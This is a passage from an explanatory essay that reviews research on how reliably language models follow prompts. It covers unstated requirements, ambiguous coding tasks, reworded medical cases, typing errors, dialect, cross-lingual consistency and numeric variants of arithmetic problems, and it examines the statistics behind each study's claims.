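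Even 22.9% probably overstates the models' performance, because the judge was instructed to count a requirement as met whenever it did not apply. Suppose one trip in five needs a visa and the model never mentions visas. It would score 80% on that requirement despite failing every time it mattered. If only one trip in fifty needed a visa, the same model would score 98% and count as having met the requirement by default.

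Two features of the list make the other figures harder to interpret. First, some requirements hardly need stating, such as that a product description must be in English or that its numbers must be accurate. A model that breaks these has failed to generalise, even though the prompt omitted them. Second, some requirements overlap. One asks for at least 500 characters and another for preferably 1,000, so a prompt without the first may still contain the second. This overlap makes omissions look less harmful than they are.

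Unstated requirements were also less stable. When Yang and colleagues excluded requirements that conflicted with one another, the satisfaction rate for a stated requirement varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with more than 7 for an unstated one. A developer who edits one line of a prompt may therefore change the output in ways unrelated to that line.

Updating the model can have the same effect. Across three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, scores on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points after an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. Moving from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version made product descriptions 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Anyone who relied on the old default would have gotten worse outputs from the same prompt.

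The researchers repeated the study on health advice and lesson planning. Models met 83.6% of requirements when the prompt stated them and 59.5% when it didn't, a gap close to the original one. The share met by default was only 25.1%, so the earlier figure of 41.1% depends a lot on the task and on who wrote the requirements. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may meet more unstated requirements; o3-mini met about a fifth more of them than Llama 3.3. But the basic result should last, because a better model still has no information about a preference that the developer never wrote down and on which reasonable people differ.

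Finding the missing requirements takes work. If a requirement is relevant to a share a of inputs, the model breaks it in a share b of those, and the developer notices a share c of the breaches, then the number of outputs to read for a 95% chance of noticing at least one breach is

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − a · b · c).

With a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and c = 1, N is 29. For the email product, where 2% of all emails are unusual and fail, N is 149, assuming the developer spots every error.

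### Consistent answers to ambiguous tasks

Running the same prompt several times and looking for disagreement would be much easier, but Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, show that this often fails to reveal an unclear prompt. The method assumes that if a prompt allows two readings, the model will sometimes follow one and sometimes the other. Several tools for detecting unclear programming tasks rely on this assumption.

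One example is a task to write a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. The description doesn't define the maximum of a list containing integers, decimals and words. Despite this ambiguity, Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions all returned the largest number, whereas the hidden tests required the largest integer.

To find out how common this is, the researchers took three sets of programming tasks, along with versions whose descriptions others had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical results on the test inputs. On average, the altered descriptions produced 2.79 times as much disagreement as the originals. Yet on MBPP, a set of beginner-level tasks, all ten programs still behaved identically for 50% to 73% of the altered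 descriptions. All ten agreed and were wrong on 10% to 16% of tasks with the original MBPP descriptions and on 23% to 55% with the altered ones.

Some simple arithmetic shows how little ten matching answers prove. If a second reading turns up in a share q of runs, the chance that k runs all miss it is

(1 − q)ᵏ.

If a reading appears in 26% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that ten samples will all miss it. Ten identical answers therefore rule out only readings that would appear more than about a quarter of the time. Ruling out a reading that appears in 1% of runs takes about 300 samples. In practice, going from 10 to 25 samples lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unanimous errors on the original MBPP tasks only from 11.1% to 8.5%.

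Richter and Papadakis also simulated a system that asks the user a question whenever its programs disagree. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, this raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it reached with the original descriptions. The system returned a wrong program without asking anything on 11% to 50% of tasks, depending on the task set.

An answer counts as wrong here if it differs from what the original task required. If someone has made the description contradictory, a good programmer could fail too, and the fault is in the specification. But unanimous errors also happen when a task is hard. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, 18% to 32% of the original tasks produced them, and damaging the descriptions barely changed the rate. Most of those errors probably come from difficulty, although worked examples in the descriptions may have made up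 for some of the missing information. Repeated runs can't show whether a faulty description or a hard task caused an error. If an assistant's email has the director's signature and the model names the assistant in all 20 runs, the developer learns about the model's default but not whether the prompt was clear.

### Small changes to clear instructions

Dong and colleagues tested models on "cousin prompts", which are variations on an existing prompt. The requirements are clear in every version, so failures should mostly be failures to generalise. They started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum word count, and wrote nine cousins for each. Three reword the prompt, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three change a number or the setting of the task. They first had to repair some of the original prompts, including one that required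 the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas.

Of the 46 models tested, GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop. It got 95.9% of the original prompts right and got all ten versions right in 78.4% of groups, a relative drop of 18.3%. The largest drop was 61.8%, for a very small Qwen model.

GPT-5's drop sounds worse than it is. If the cousins were no harder than the originals, independent errors would leave it with 0.959¹⁰, or 65.8%, of groups fully correct. It did better than that, so its errors must cluster in certain groups, as they would if it had persistent trouble with a few requirements. The study compares the cousins with ten runs of the unchanged prompt for Llama-3.3-70B and three Qwen models:

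| Model | Accuracy | All ten repeats correct | All ten versions correct | Drop from repetition | Further drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 6.5 | 14.6 |

For the three Qwen models, repetition alone accounts for more than half of the drop. That share is probably an overestimate, because the repeats used random sampling and the cousin prompts did not. Even so, the further drop is 12 to 18 points for every model.

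Most of the drop in reliability across versions of a prompt doesn't come from rewording. Llama-3.3-70B answered an original prompt and three rewordings of it all correctly in 88.9% of groups. With three prompts that added requirements in place of the rewordings, the figure was 80.0%, and with three that changed the task, it was 80.6%. The corresponding figures for GPT-5 were 90.4%, 86.5% and 88.7%. Part of the difference reflects the added difficulty of the changed prompts.

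The type of requirement made a larger difference. Averaged over six models, the score for adding a title fell from 99.1% for single prompts to 96.0% for whole groups, while the score for writing entirely in capitals fell from 79.7% to 38.7%. The score for JSON, a structured format that many pipelines ask for, fell from 92.5% to 56.8%, though judging by the scores, there were only 17 groups of JSON prompts. Dong and colleagues also added a general instruction to follow the user's instructions well, but it didn't help. Giving the model an unrelated persona sometimes lowered the group score, by up to 8.2%.

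### Requirements unlike those in training

Models could score well on IFEval because they were trained on the same types of requirement. It has only 25 types, and developers commonly generate training data from that list. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of requirement, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, although many models scored above 80% on IFEval.

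The paper attributes the gap to overfitting, but it also says the new requirements were chosen to be challenging. A requirement can be hard without being unfamiliar, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4.1 was trained on. The scores date from mid-2025, several model generations ago, so they don't necessarily describe current models.

The better evidence comes from models that the researchers trained themselves, because they knew what the training data covered. For example, they trained one model on sentence limits between 20 and 40 and tested it on limits between 1 and 20, with similar shifts for other requirements. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the tested range. A model trained on a wider range that included the tested one did as well as that second model or better. Performance on a clear instruction of a familiar type therefore depended on whether the training data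 contained similar numbers. Studies in this literature rarely show a generalisation failure where the training data is known.

Training on more types of requirement also improved performance on new types. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu model improved from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench after training on IFEval's types and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. But its score on a general test of answer quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In the most extreme example, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and include certain keywords in its answer. It printed the keywords over and over and never mentioned the flowers. A pipeline that automatically checks only format would have passed that output.

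### How many requirements one prompt can carry

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the failures that omissions cause by writing all the requirements into the prompt. Models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt contained just one, but with 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. About 11.4% of requirement pairs conflicted. For instance, telling the model to write for readers who know little about code made it less likely to describe error handling or libraries. Scores on some other requirements fell without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's score on the instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

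The researchers then used software to revise the 19-requirement prompts for Llama 3.3, with a separate score for each requirement. One method rewrote and reordered the list, and another searched for the best subset of requirements to include. The average gain was 4.8 points, about a quarter of the earlier loss, and the gain on travel advice was less than one point. The separate scores may not be essential, since a general prompt optimiser with the same budget came within 0.2 points of the rewriting method on the code task.

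The second method shortened prompts by more than 40%, largely by dropping requirements that the model met anyway. This saves money, but the study also found that unstated requirements are more likely to break when the model changes. The paper recommends that developers who use this method keep testing the dropped requirements.

Much stronger models have appeared since, and results from 2026 seem at first to disagree about them. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve requirements at a time. The average share of requirements met, with k in the prompt, closely followed

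0.720 · 0.922ᵏ⁻¹.

When given eight requirements, models met about 41% of the individual requirements but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model, met every requirement less than half the time once there were seven, and twelve of the 15 models dropped below half at three or fewer.

Vasileva found that failures on different requirements were nearly independent, so a model that misses one is only slightly more likely to miss another. The chance of meeting all the requirements is therefore close to the product of the individual success rates, and rearranging the list won't help much. But this calculation doesn't work with rates averaged across models. Eight independent requirements at 41% each would give a joint success rate of 0.08%, while the reported rate is 5.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from pooling strong models with weak ones, since a few models that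 satisfy most of the requirements supply nearly all of the successes. A developer needs to know how the joint success rate falls as requirements are added for one model and one set of requirements.

These requirements were also unusually difficult. They include avoiding a given letter throughout and writing a sentence that correctly states its own length. The average model failed nearly three in ten requirements even when it was given only one. Scoring was another problem, because the program looked for the answer between two markers and graded the whole response if they were missing. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro left out the markers in about three responses in ten, so the program may have graded their working notes along with their answers.

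In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, with ten to 160 rules. No model produced a single fully compliant response with 80 rules or more, whether the rules came as a list, a table or plain prose. The models could still have followed each rule quite reliably. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would produce a fully compliant response only 1.7% of the time.

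The most encouraging results come from *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to write documents from an outline, with each requirement attached to one section. Prompts contained up to 80 requirements. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96, Kimi K3 0.95 and the small GPT-5 nano 0.59. These scores give credit for each requirement separately, so they don't contradict Eliav's zeros. Each step up in the number of requirements elsewhere in the document lowered the score on a given section by about 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and about 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

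Even with far fewer requirements, no model scored above 0.85 when they applied to the whole text and there was no outline. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano both averaged 0.71. GPT-5.5 easily beats the smaller model elsewhere, so limited ability is unlikely to be the full explanation. The whole-text prompts may be less clear about what counts as compliance. The grading could also be at fault, since the LLM judge's verdicts matched human verdicts only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

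DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was tested in both studies, met 22.4% of Vasileva's requirements but scored 0.94 on the outlined documents of Goldstein and colleagues and 0.81 on the whole-text ones. The number of requirements can't explain a difference this large, because the outlined documents had far more. The content of the requirements and the scoring method matter more. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) makes the same point with single requirements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided forbidden keywords 99.6% of the time but hit a target readability range only 60% of the time, less often than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

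So the older finding that 19 requirements overwhelm a model no longer holds for the strongest models when each requirement has its own place in the output. A pipeline that fills in separate fields probably resembles that case. The finding still holds for small models, which many pipelines use because they are cheap. For any model, the chance that an output meets every requirement keeps falling as the list grows.

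### One prompt and many inputs

In a pipeline, the prompt stays the same and the inputs vary, whereas in IFEval and IFBench the instruction is the entire input and there is no document to process. Yang and colleagues did run each prompt on 100 inputs, but they report averages, which can be the same whether a model fails occasionally on every input or consistently on a few.

The test for a missing rule described earlier, which adds the rule and checks both unusual and ordinary emails, does vary the inputs. Its result can be written as one number. Let A be accuracy, with the type of email and the state of the prompt in brackets. Then

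D = [A(unusual, rule) − A(unusual, no rule)] − [A(ordinary, rule) − A(ordinary, no rule)].

Suppose that telling the model to ignore names in the body raises accuracy on emails about public figures from 60% to 90% and leaves ordinary emails at 98%. The gap between the two groups then falls from 38 points to 8, so D is 30 points. If accuracy on the unusual emails only reaches 62%, the missing rule was a minor part of the problem.

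Even a D of 30 points wouldn't prove that the original prompt was unclear, because a human reader may not need the rule. It also wouldn't show which feature of those emails misled the model. The cause might be the fame of the name, its position in the text or the number of times it occurs, and testing these requires editing the emails while keeping the prompt the same.

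## Experiments that change an input's wording but not its meaning

The simplest of these experiments is an invariance test, which changes an input in a way that should leave the correct output unchanged. For example, if a developer replaces "Elon Musk" in the body of the email with an unknown name, the pipeline should return the same answer, because the sender is still the person in the "From" line. The name "invariance test" comes from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They borrowed the idea from software engineers, who often test a program by its inputs and outputs without looking at the code.

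Tests in late 2019 changed the wording of tweets about airlines without changing their sentiment, then ran them through sentiment analysis services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the predicted sentiment of 6% to 10% of tweets, and replacing one place name with another changed it for 7% to 21%. Those services did only one task and took no prompt, so the figures don't apply to current models, but the method works just as well on prompted models.

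Its attraction is that it needs no answer key. If two versions of an input have the same right answer and the outputs differ, at least one output is wrong. So if e is the error rate on the original inputs and e′ the error rate on the changed ones,

e + e′ ≥ flip rate.

A flip rate of 10% therefore means an average error rate of at least 5% across the two versions, and we can establish this without labelling any emails. A lack of flips doesn't show that the pipeline is accurate, because one that returned "Elon Musk" for every email would pass every invariance test.

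These experiments work only if the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. Swapping a patient's gender, for example, can change the right answer. Doctors usually look harder for internal bleeding when a man has iron deficiency, because menstruation can't explain it. The best check is to give both versions to competent people who have the same instructions as the model. If their answers change, the edit probably changed the evidence, and a model whose answer also changed may have been right.

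### MedPerturb

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, made this comparison with 200 descriptions of patients. Half were messages from patients, taken from posts on a Reddit medical forum or questions from cancer patients with a short summary of their records. Llama-3-8B rewrote each message in four separate ways, swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound unsure, or making the language more colourful. The other half were formal case descriptions, mostly in the style of medical exams. For each of these, GPT-4 wrote a conversation between doctor and patient, then a summary of the patient's side of it. Including the originals, the dataset has 800 texts.

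Each text came with three yes/no questions: whether the patient should self-manage at home, whether the patient should come in to a clinic or emergency department, and whether the patient needs a test, referral or other medical resource. GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each question three times, for a total of 28,800 answers. Three medical students from a pool of 36 also answered each question, for a total of 7,200 answers. No student saw two versions of the same case.

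In the paper, changes to gender and style affected the models more than the students, while changes to format affected the students more. When students read a summary instead of the original case, they recommended self-management over 30% more often and medical resources about 20% less often, while the models' overall rates hardly changed.

The result for gender and style is weaker than it looks because of how the paper measures stability. It uses mutual information, which captures how well the answer to the original text, a, predicts the answer to the changed text, b:

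MI = Σ P(a, b) · log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ], summed over the possible pairs of answers.

Mutual information also depends on how much the answers vary from patient to patient, and the models almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended a resource. A model that says yes to the same 98 patients out of 100 in both versions never changes an answer, but it scores only 0.14 bits. Readers who say yes half the time and change their answer on one patient in five would score 0.28 bits. The models could therefore have scored low because their answers varied so little between patients, whether or not rewording the messages changed those answers.

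The students' answers also changed more with the style changes than the headline result suggests. On the cancer messages, the majority of students and the majority of models agreed about self-management in 38% of cases before the colourful rewording and 94% after it. The models had hardly ever recommended self-management before the rewording, so the change must have come mainly from the students.

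Llama-3-8B was instructed to change the language of patients' messages, but it also added content. One cancer patient originally wrote of feeling lightheaded and nearly passing out. In the colourful version, the patient is "totally freaked out" and wonders about going to the emergency room. The unsure version adds a guess about low blood pressure and the idea of drinking some water. On average, the style changes made messages 45% to 62% longer.

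The summaries also changed the evidence. One case describes a 45-year-old man with a flaky rash. Its summary omits his age and sex, presents the doctor's findings as the patient's own account, and adds that the patient has no known allergies, which the original never mentions. Students who became less worried after reading such summaries may have been responding sensibly to the changed evidence, so the models' steadiness isn't clearly a strength. Gourabathina and colleagues consider the possibility that the summaries obscured relevant information.

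The questions also don't say how serious or how likely a problem must be before a patient should come in, so two careful readers could apply different thresholds. The students received more help with this than the models did, in the form of three worked examples with reasons and a note that a patient can both self-manage and book a visit. This extra help could explain part of the study's largest gap, in which students recommended self-management about 37% more than the models did.

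Even with that help, the students agreed only modestly with one another (Fleiss' kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). Nearly a third were in their first two years of medical school, so inexperience may have contributed. But by the criterion proposed earlier, the prompt did not determine the right answer for many of these patients. When a case lies near a threshold the prompt doesn't state, a trivial edit can change a model's answer, and the omission is at least part of the cause.

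### A second study, with physicians

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed several of these problems in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They gave the same prompt to models and to ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and was told to add at most one or two intensifiers or hedges per sentence. The questions still had no explicit threshold, but the physicians agreed closely on the answers (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the prompt was clear enough for them in most cases.

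Physicians read 2,454 of the study's 6,232 texts, with three physicians reading each one. Their majority answer to the original text served as the answer key. The researchers then excluded every case in which the majority answer changed after the rewording, which removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the question. Some of those changes must be due to chance, because different physicians read the two versions, but the share is still large for edits that were supposed to be irrelevant.

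On the remaining cases, the models' accuracy fell anyway:

| Reader | Accuracy on all original texts | Change after rewording, where the physicians' majority held (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |

The physicians' +0.8 is to be expected, since the researchers selected cases on which the physicians' majority was stable. The models' losses are the main finding, and they may understate how many answers changed. In one case, a patient had stomach trouble after a spicy lunch and reported both diarrhoea and constipation. When "it seems I have" became "it seems I might have", along with a few similar hedges, all five models switched from recommending no test to recommending one. The physicians recommended none either time.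 In another case, a cancer patient had trouble swallowing for a week. When the wording became slightly more tentative, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or any tests, although the physicians still recommended both.

By the earlier criterion, these look like generalisation failures, but it is less clear that gender or tone caused them. On the Reddit messages, DeepSeek's accuracy about visits fell from 81% to between 52% and 62% under all four edits. Swapping gender and adding "maybe" in places lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so the cause may be something else the edits share, perhaps that GPT-4o had edited the text. A neutral paraphrase by GPT-4o would have tested this, but the study doesn't include one. Yang and colleagues did include paraphrases, which changed about as many answers to medical exam questions as gender swaps did.

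The physicians and the models in this study had the same prompt, but most of the models still recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Unequal instructions therefore can't be the whole reason for the models' caution in MedPerturb. None of the five models is from the current generation, so these effects may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

### Changes to the patient's text and to the instruction

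MedPerturb includes a small experiment in an appendix, run at temperature zero, that varies the instruction instead of the patient's text. Telling the models they were oncologists instead of physicians changed 2% to 16% of their answers about cancer patients. Asking all three questions in one prompt, instead of separately, changed 11% to 21% of answers. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the outputs as largely similar, but changes of this size could matter to a hospital that merged three prompts to save money. Because this experiment varied the prompt, it can't explain why a model given one fixed prompt answers differently for two similar patients.

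In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reworded 100 medical exam questions by either replacing words with synonyms or restructuring sentences. The models tested were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models, all old by now. The share of valid responses fell from 98% or 99% to about 96% with the synonyms and to between 93% and 95% with the restructured sentences. Alkaeed calls such unpredictability unacceptable in medicine, but a drop of about five questions in a hundred is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion.

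One of its examples shows why the separation matters. A reworded prompt still led to the correct diagnosis, but the model labelled its answer "My answer is" instead of "answer", as the instructions had specified. That would break a program that reads the output, but the error is in the format and is unrelated to how the model read the patient's case. Some of the study's synonyms are also doubtful. It replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it.

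Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025), in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, changed only the patient's text. They had a language model write 3,600 sets of descriptions, each giving the same symptoms in a clear, a rambling and a very rambling version. They then trained three small models on clear descriptions and tested them on all three kinds. BERT, a model from 2018, dropped from 98.3% to 79.2% accuracy on the most rambling text, and Flan-T5 dropped from 97.1% to 87.1%.

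Here the reference set is known, but these models learned the task from labelled examples, so the results are weak evidence about a large model that follows a prompt. The rambling versions also don't always preserve the evidence. In the paper's example, a patient with psoriasis has sensitive skin and dented nails. The longest version adds hives, high pollen counts and a story about a new cat, from which a doctor could reasonably suspect an allergy.

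### Typing errors

Typing errors are a cleaner test, at least when there are only a few. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added them to the input but not the instruction. Their program imitates human typing errors. It simulates hitting neighbouring keys on the language's keyboard layout, drops letters, and transposes two letters only if different hands would type them. It doesn't change numbers, because a wrong digit would change the correct answer. They tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, in up to 12 languages.

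When one word in ten contained an error, the average scores of the models trained to follow instructions fell by 4% to 10% of their original value. Larger models lost less in two of the three model families. The smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% and the largest 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. The task and the language mattered more than size. Scores barely fell on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and fell most on multi-step mathematics. Gemma's scores didn't fall at all in English but fell by 11.9% in Russian, and Qwen's fell by 17.5% in Bengali. Adding more worked examples to the prompt often raised scores but left the gap between clean and misspelt inputs about the same.

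With errors in 70% of words, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters solved 38.8% of school mathematics problems when the errors imitated human typing mistakes, but only 12.0% when the program inserting them ignored the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had seen plenty of ordinary typing errors in training. If so, accuracy depends on how familiar the errors are as well as how much of the text they damage, as we would expect if the failures come from a limit on generalisation.

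Another possibility is that random errors are harder for anyone to read. The researchers asked the people they recruited only whether the errors looked natural, not whether they could still solve the problem. The meaning almost certainly survived when 10% of words had errors but may not have at 70%, so the smaller losses at 10% are better evidence of a fault in the models. Those losses probably overstate the problem for today's largest models, given the trend with model size, but nothing in this study can confirm that.

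### Dialect

Dialect can suggest where a writer comes from and, in the United States, often their race, whereas a typing error reveals almost nothing about the writer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which language models produced fairly positive stereotypes when a text named African Americans explicitly but negative ones when only the dialect implied the writer's race. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, apparently because their training with human feedback had suppressed open prejudice but not the hidden kind.

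Two years later, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of tweets that express the same intent in Standard American English and African-American Vernacular English. The models still associated the two versions with different traits. An invariance test is especially useful here because no single trait is the right answer, and the test only requires that the models treat both versions the same.

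The bias grew when the prompt contained both tweets, and it grew again when the prompt labelled the dialects. A pipeline that ranks several messages in one prompt may therefore be more biased than one that scores them separately. Further training on matched pairs reduced the bias for some traits when each prompt contained one tweet, but didn't reliably reduce it when the prompt contained both. Developers should test for this bias using the same arrangement as their pipeline.

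Models also tend to standardise dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models favoured continuations in standard English after a text in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of them favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Whether this is an error depends on the task. The course-review pipeline described earlier has to return supporting quotes, so correcting their grammar would be an error. If it only had to write a summary, the prompt would probably leave the choice of dialect open. Prompting shifted the preference less than a method that alters the model's internal activity, so adding a line to the prompt may not be enough to preserve the dialect.

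*Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that text in the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. Few other kinds of input have such estimates. Rarity is a plausible cause of the failures, but later training may also contribute. The same paper cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's outputs during that training, often give lower scores to text in the dialect. These studies measure stereotypes and preferences, not how often a model would extract the wrong date or complaint from a message in dialect.

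### Input language

Translation changes every word of an input, but some recent models still answer consistently. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes and Claude on 93.8%, but Llama did so on only 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Of Mistral's answers, 17% were yes in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on only about 28 answers.

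Lopsided answers distort this measure too, this time by making a model look more stable. Grok and Qwen each gave the same answer across languages on 83.3% of votes. But Grok answered no to most proposals, and four independent sets of answers with its rates of yes and no would all agree on about 61% of votes by chance. Qwen answered yes about half the time, which puts its chance agreement at about 12%, so its 83.3% is much stronger evidence of consistency.

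On questions with right answers, consistency partly reflects knowledge. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes that a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, so it compares methods separately on pairs of answers where both are right, both are wrong, or only one is right. This matters for less widely used languages. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.8 for agreement between its Spanish and English answers, but 35.6 for Swahili and English. Extra training for consistency raised the Spanish score by 4.5 points but did not raise the Swahili score, perhaps because the model understands too little Swahili for the training to help. Larger models are more accurate, but *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models in six languages and still found noticeable variation in several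 with over 20 billion parameters.

Those studies translate the question. A pipeline more often has a fixed English prompt and documents in several languages. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) comes closer to that case by testing how the language of the evidence affects how well models comprehend it. It found a gap between languages in every model tested. The gap was smaller for articles that were probably in the models' training data. A developer who tests a pipeline on well-known older documents may therefore overestimate how well it will handle new ones in the same language.

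It is unclear whether answers should be the same in every language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of a model that offers a user from Mexico the typically American answer in every language, which is consistent but ignores what the user said about themselves. Some variation may be reasonable adaptation, and *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the differences between Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses in six European languages as systematic and interpretable.

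*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) surveyed professionals in medicine and language technology, then had 11 open models answer as such professionals would. The models overestimated support for identical answers across languages. Among the medical professionals, support was lowest among Americans surveyed in English and highest among those surveyed in German, but the models favoured consistency most when prompted in English and least when prompted in German. The developer therefore has to decide whether a translated question should get the same answer, because models judge this poorly. For example, a message in Spanish may come from Madrid or Miami, which have different emergency numbers, and the model doesn't have to guess which one applies if the prompt says which country the patients live in.

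## Experiments that change an input's content or length

A pipeline that ignores its input would pass every invariance test, so developers also need tests that change the correct answer. If the name in the "From" line changes and the prompt stays the same, the sender the pipeline returns should change too. A related test leaves the answer in place but adds text around it, such as twenty pages of earlier correspondence.

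### New numbers in old problems

Arithmetic problems suit this design because a program can calculate the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh-Vahid and colleagues examined whether high scores on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions, reflected stable reasoning. They tested models on variants of its problems.

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the process. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question asks for the total. The model GPT-OSS 120B turns this into a formula,

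total = a + a / d,

with a = 48 and d = 2, and a program checks that the formula gives the known answer, 72. The model then proposes new values, here a = 30 and d = 5, and the program calculates the new answer, 30 + 6 = 36. Finally, the model lists the words that need to change and the program replaces them, so that "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many". Writing that Natalia sold 5 clips in May would be a mistake, because it would turn a proportion into an amount.

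Barker and colleagues started from problems that GPT-OSS had solved and discarded any new version that failed their automatic checks. Only 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems (39%) remained, compared with over 93% in two sets of simpler problems, MAWPS and MultiArith. On the remaining GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS got 87.8% right, DeepSeek-R1 80.6% and Gemma 4 74.2%. The paper reports these results as drops of 12.2, 19.4 and 25.8 points from 100%.

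The drops for two of the models should not be measured from 100%, because DeepSeek-R1 had solved only 83.0% of the full set of 2,000 original problems and Gemma 4 only 81.4%. Their accuracy on the 1,885 would have been at most 88.0% and 86.3%, even if GPT-OSS had solved every problem they did. If the surviving problems are typical of the 1,885, the drops are at most about 7 and 12 points. The error is clearer on MAWPS, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.4% on the original problems and 96.6% on the new ones, but the paper lists a drop of 3.4 points because it measures from 100%.

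The baseline is also too high for GPT-OSS, which will have solved some of the original problems by luck. Its overall accuracy on GSM8K was 94.3%. If every problem were equally hard for it, a second attempt at them would also score 94.3%, and the new numbers would account for only about 6 of the 12 points. The more its errors cluster on particular problems, the closer the effect of the new numbers comes to the full 12 points. Running the original problems again would have shown how large that effect was.

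All three models probably still lose some accuracy on GSM8K. The questions are clear, so most of the errors look like generalisation failures, although the automatic checks may have missed some faulty problems. On the simpler sets, every model got at least 96.6% of the new versions right.

### Prompts from other months, users and places

Inputs also change without anyone planning it. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied such changes in 479,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They divided the prompts by time, by user group (how early people started using the chatbot and how heavily they used it) and by location (nine regions, such as Tokyo and California). They trained three small models, Llama 3 8B and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, on one part of the data and tested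 them on another. This produced 81 trained models and 192 pairings of training and test data.

Unlike studies that merely assume a shift, this one names its reference set, which is the prompts in the final stage of training, and measures how far the test prompts depart from it. It uses four measures. MAUVE groups similar prompts into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets, with 1 meaning identical distributions and values near 0 meaning almost no overlap. The Δ-score is a probability,

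Δ = P[D(X) ≤ D(Y)],

where D is how typical a prompt is of the training set, X is a random training prompt and Y is a random test prompt. It is 0.5 when there is no shift and falls as the test prompts become less typical. BLEU counts shared sequences of words. Perplexity, which captures how improbable the trained model finds the test prompts, was the least informative of the four, perhaps because the base models had already seen so much text.

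To measure performance, Seegmiller and Preum compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model trained on data from the test group. For each pairing, GPT-4o judged which model responded better to each of 100 prompts.

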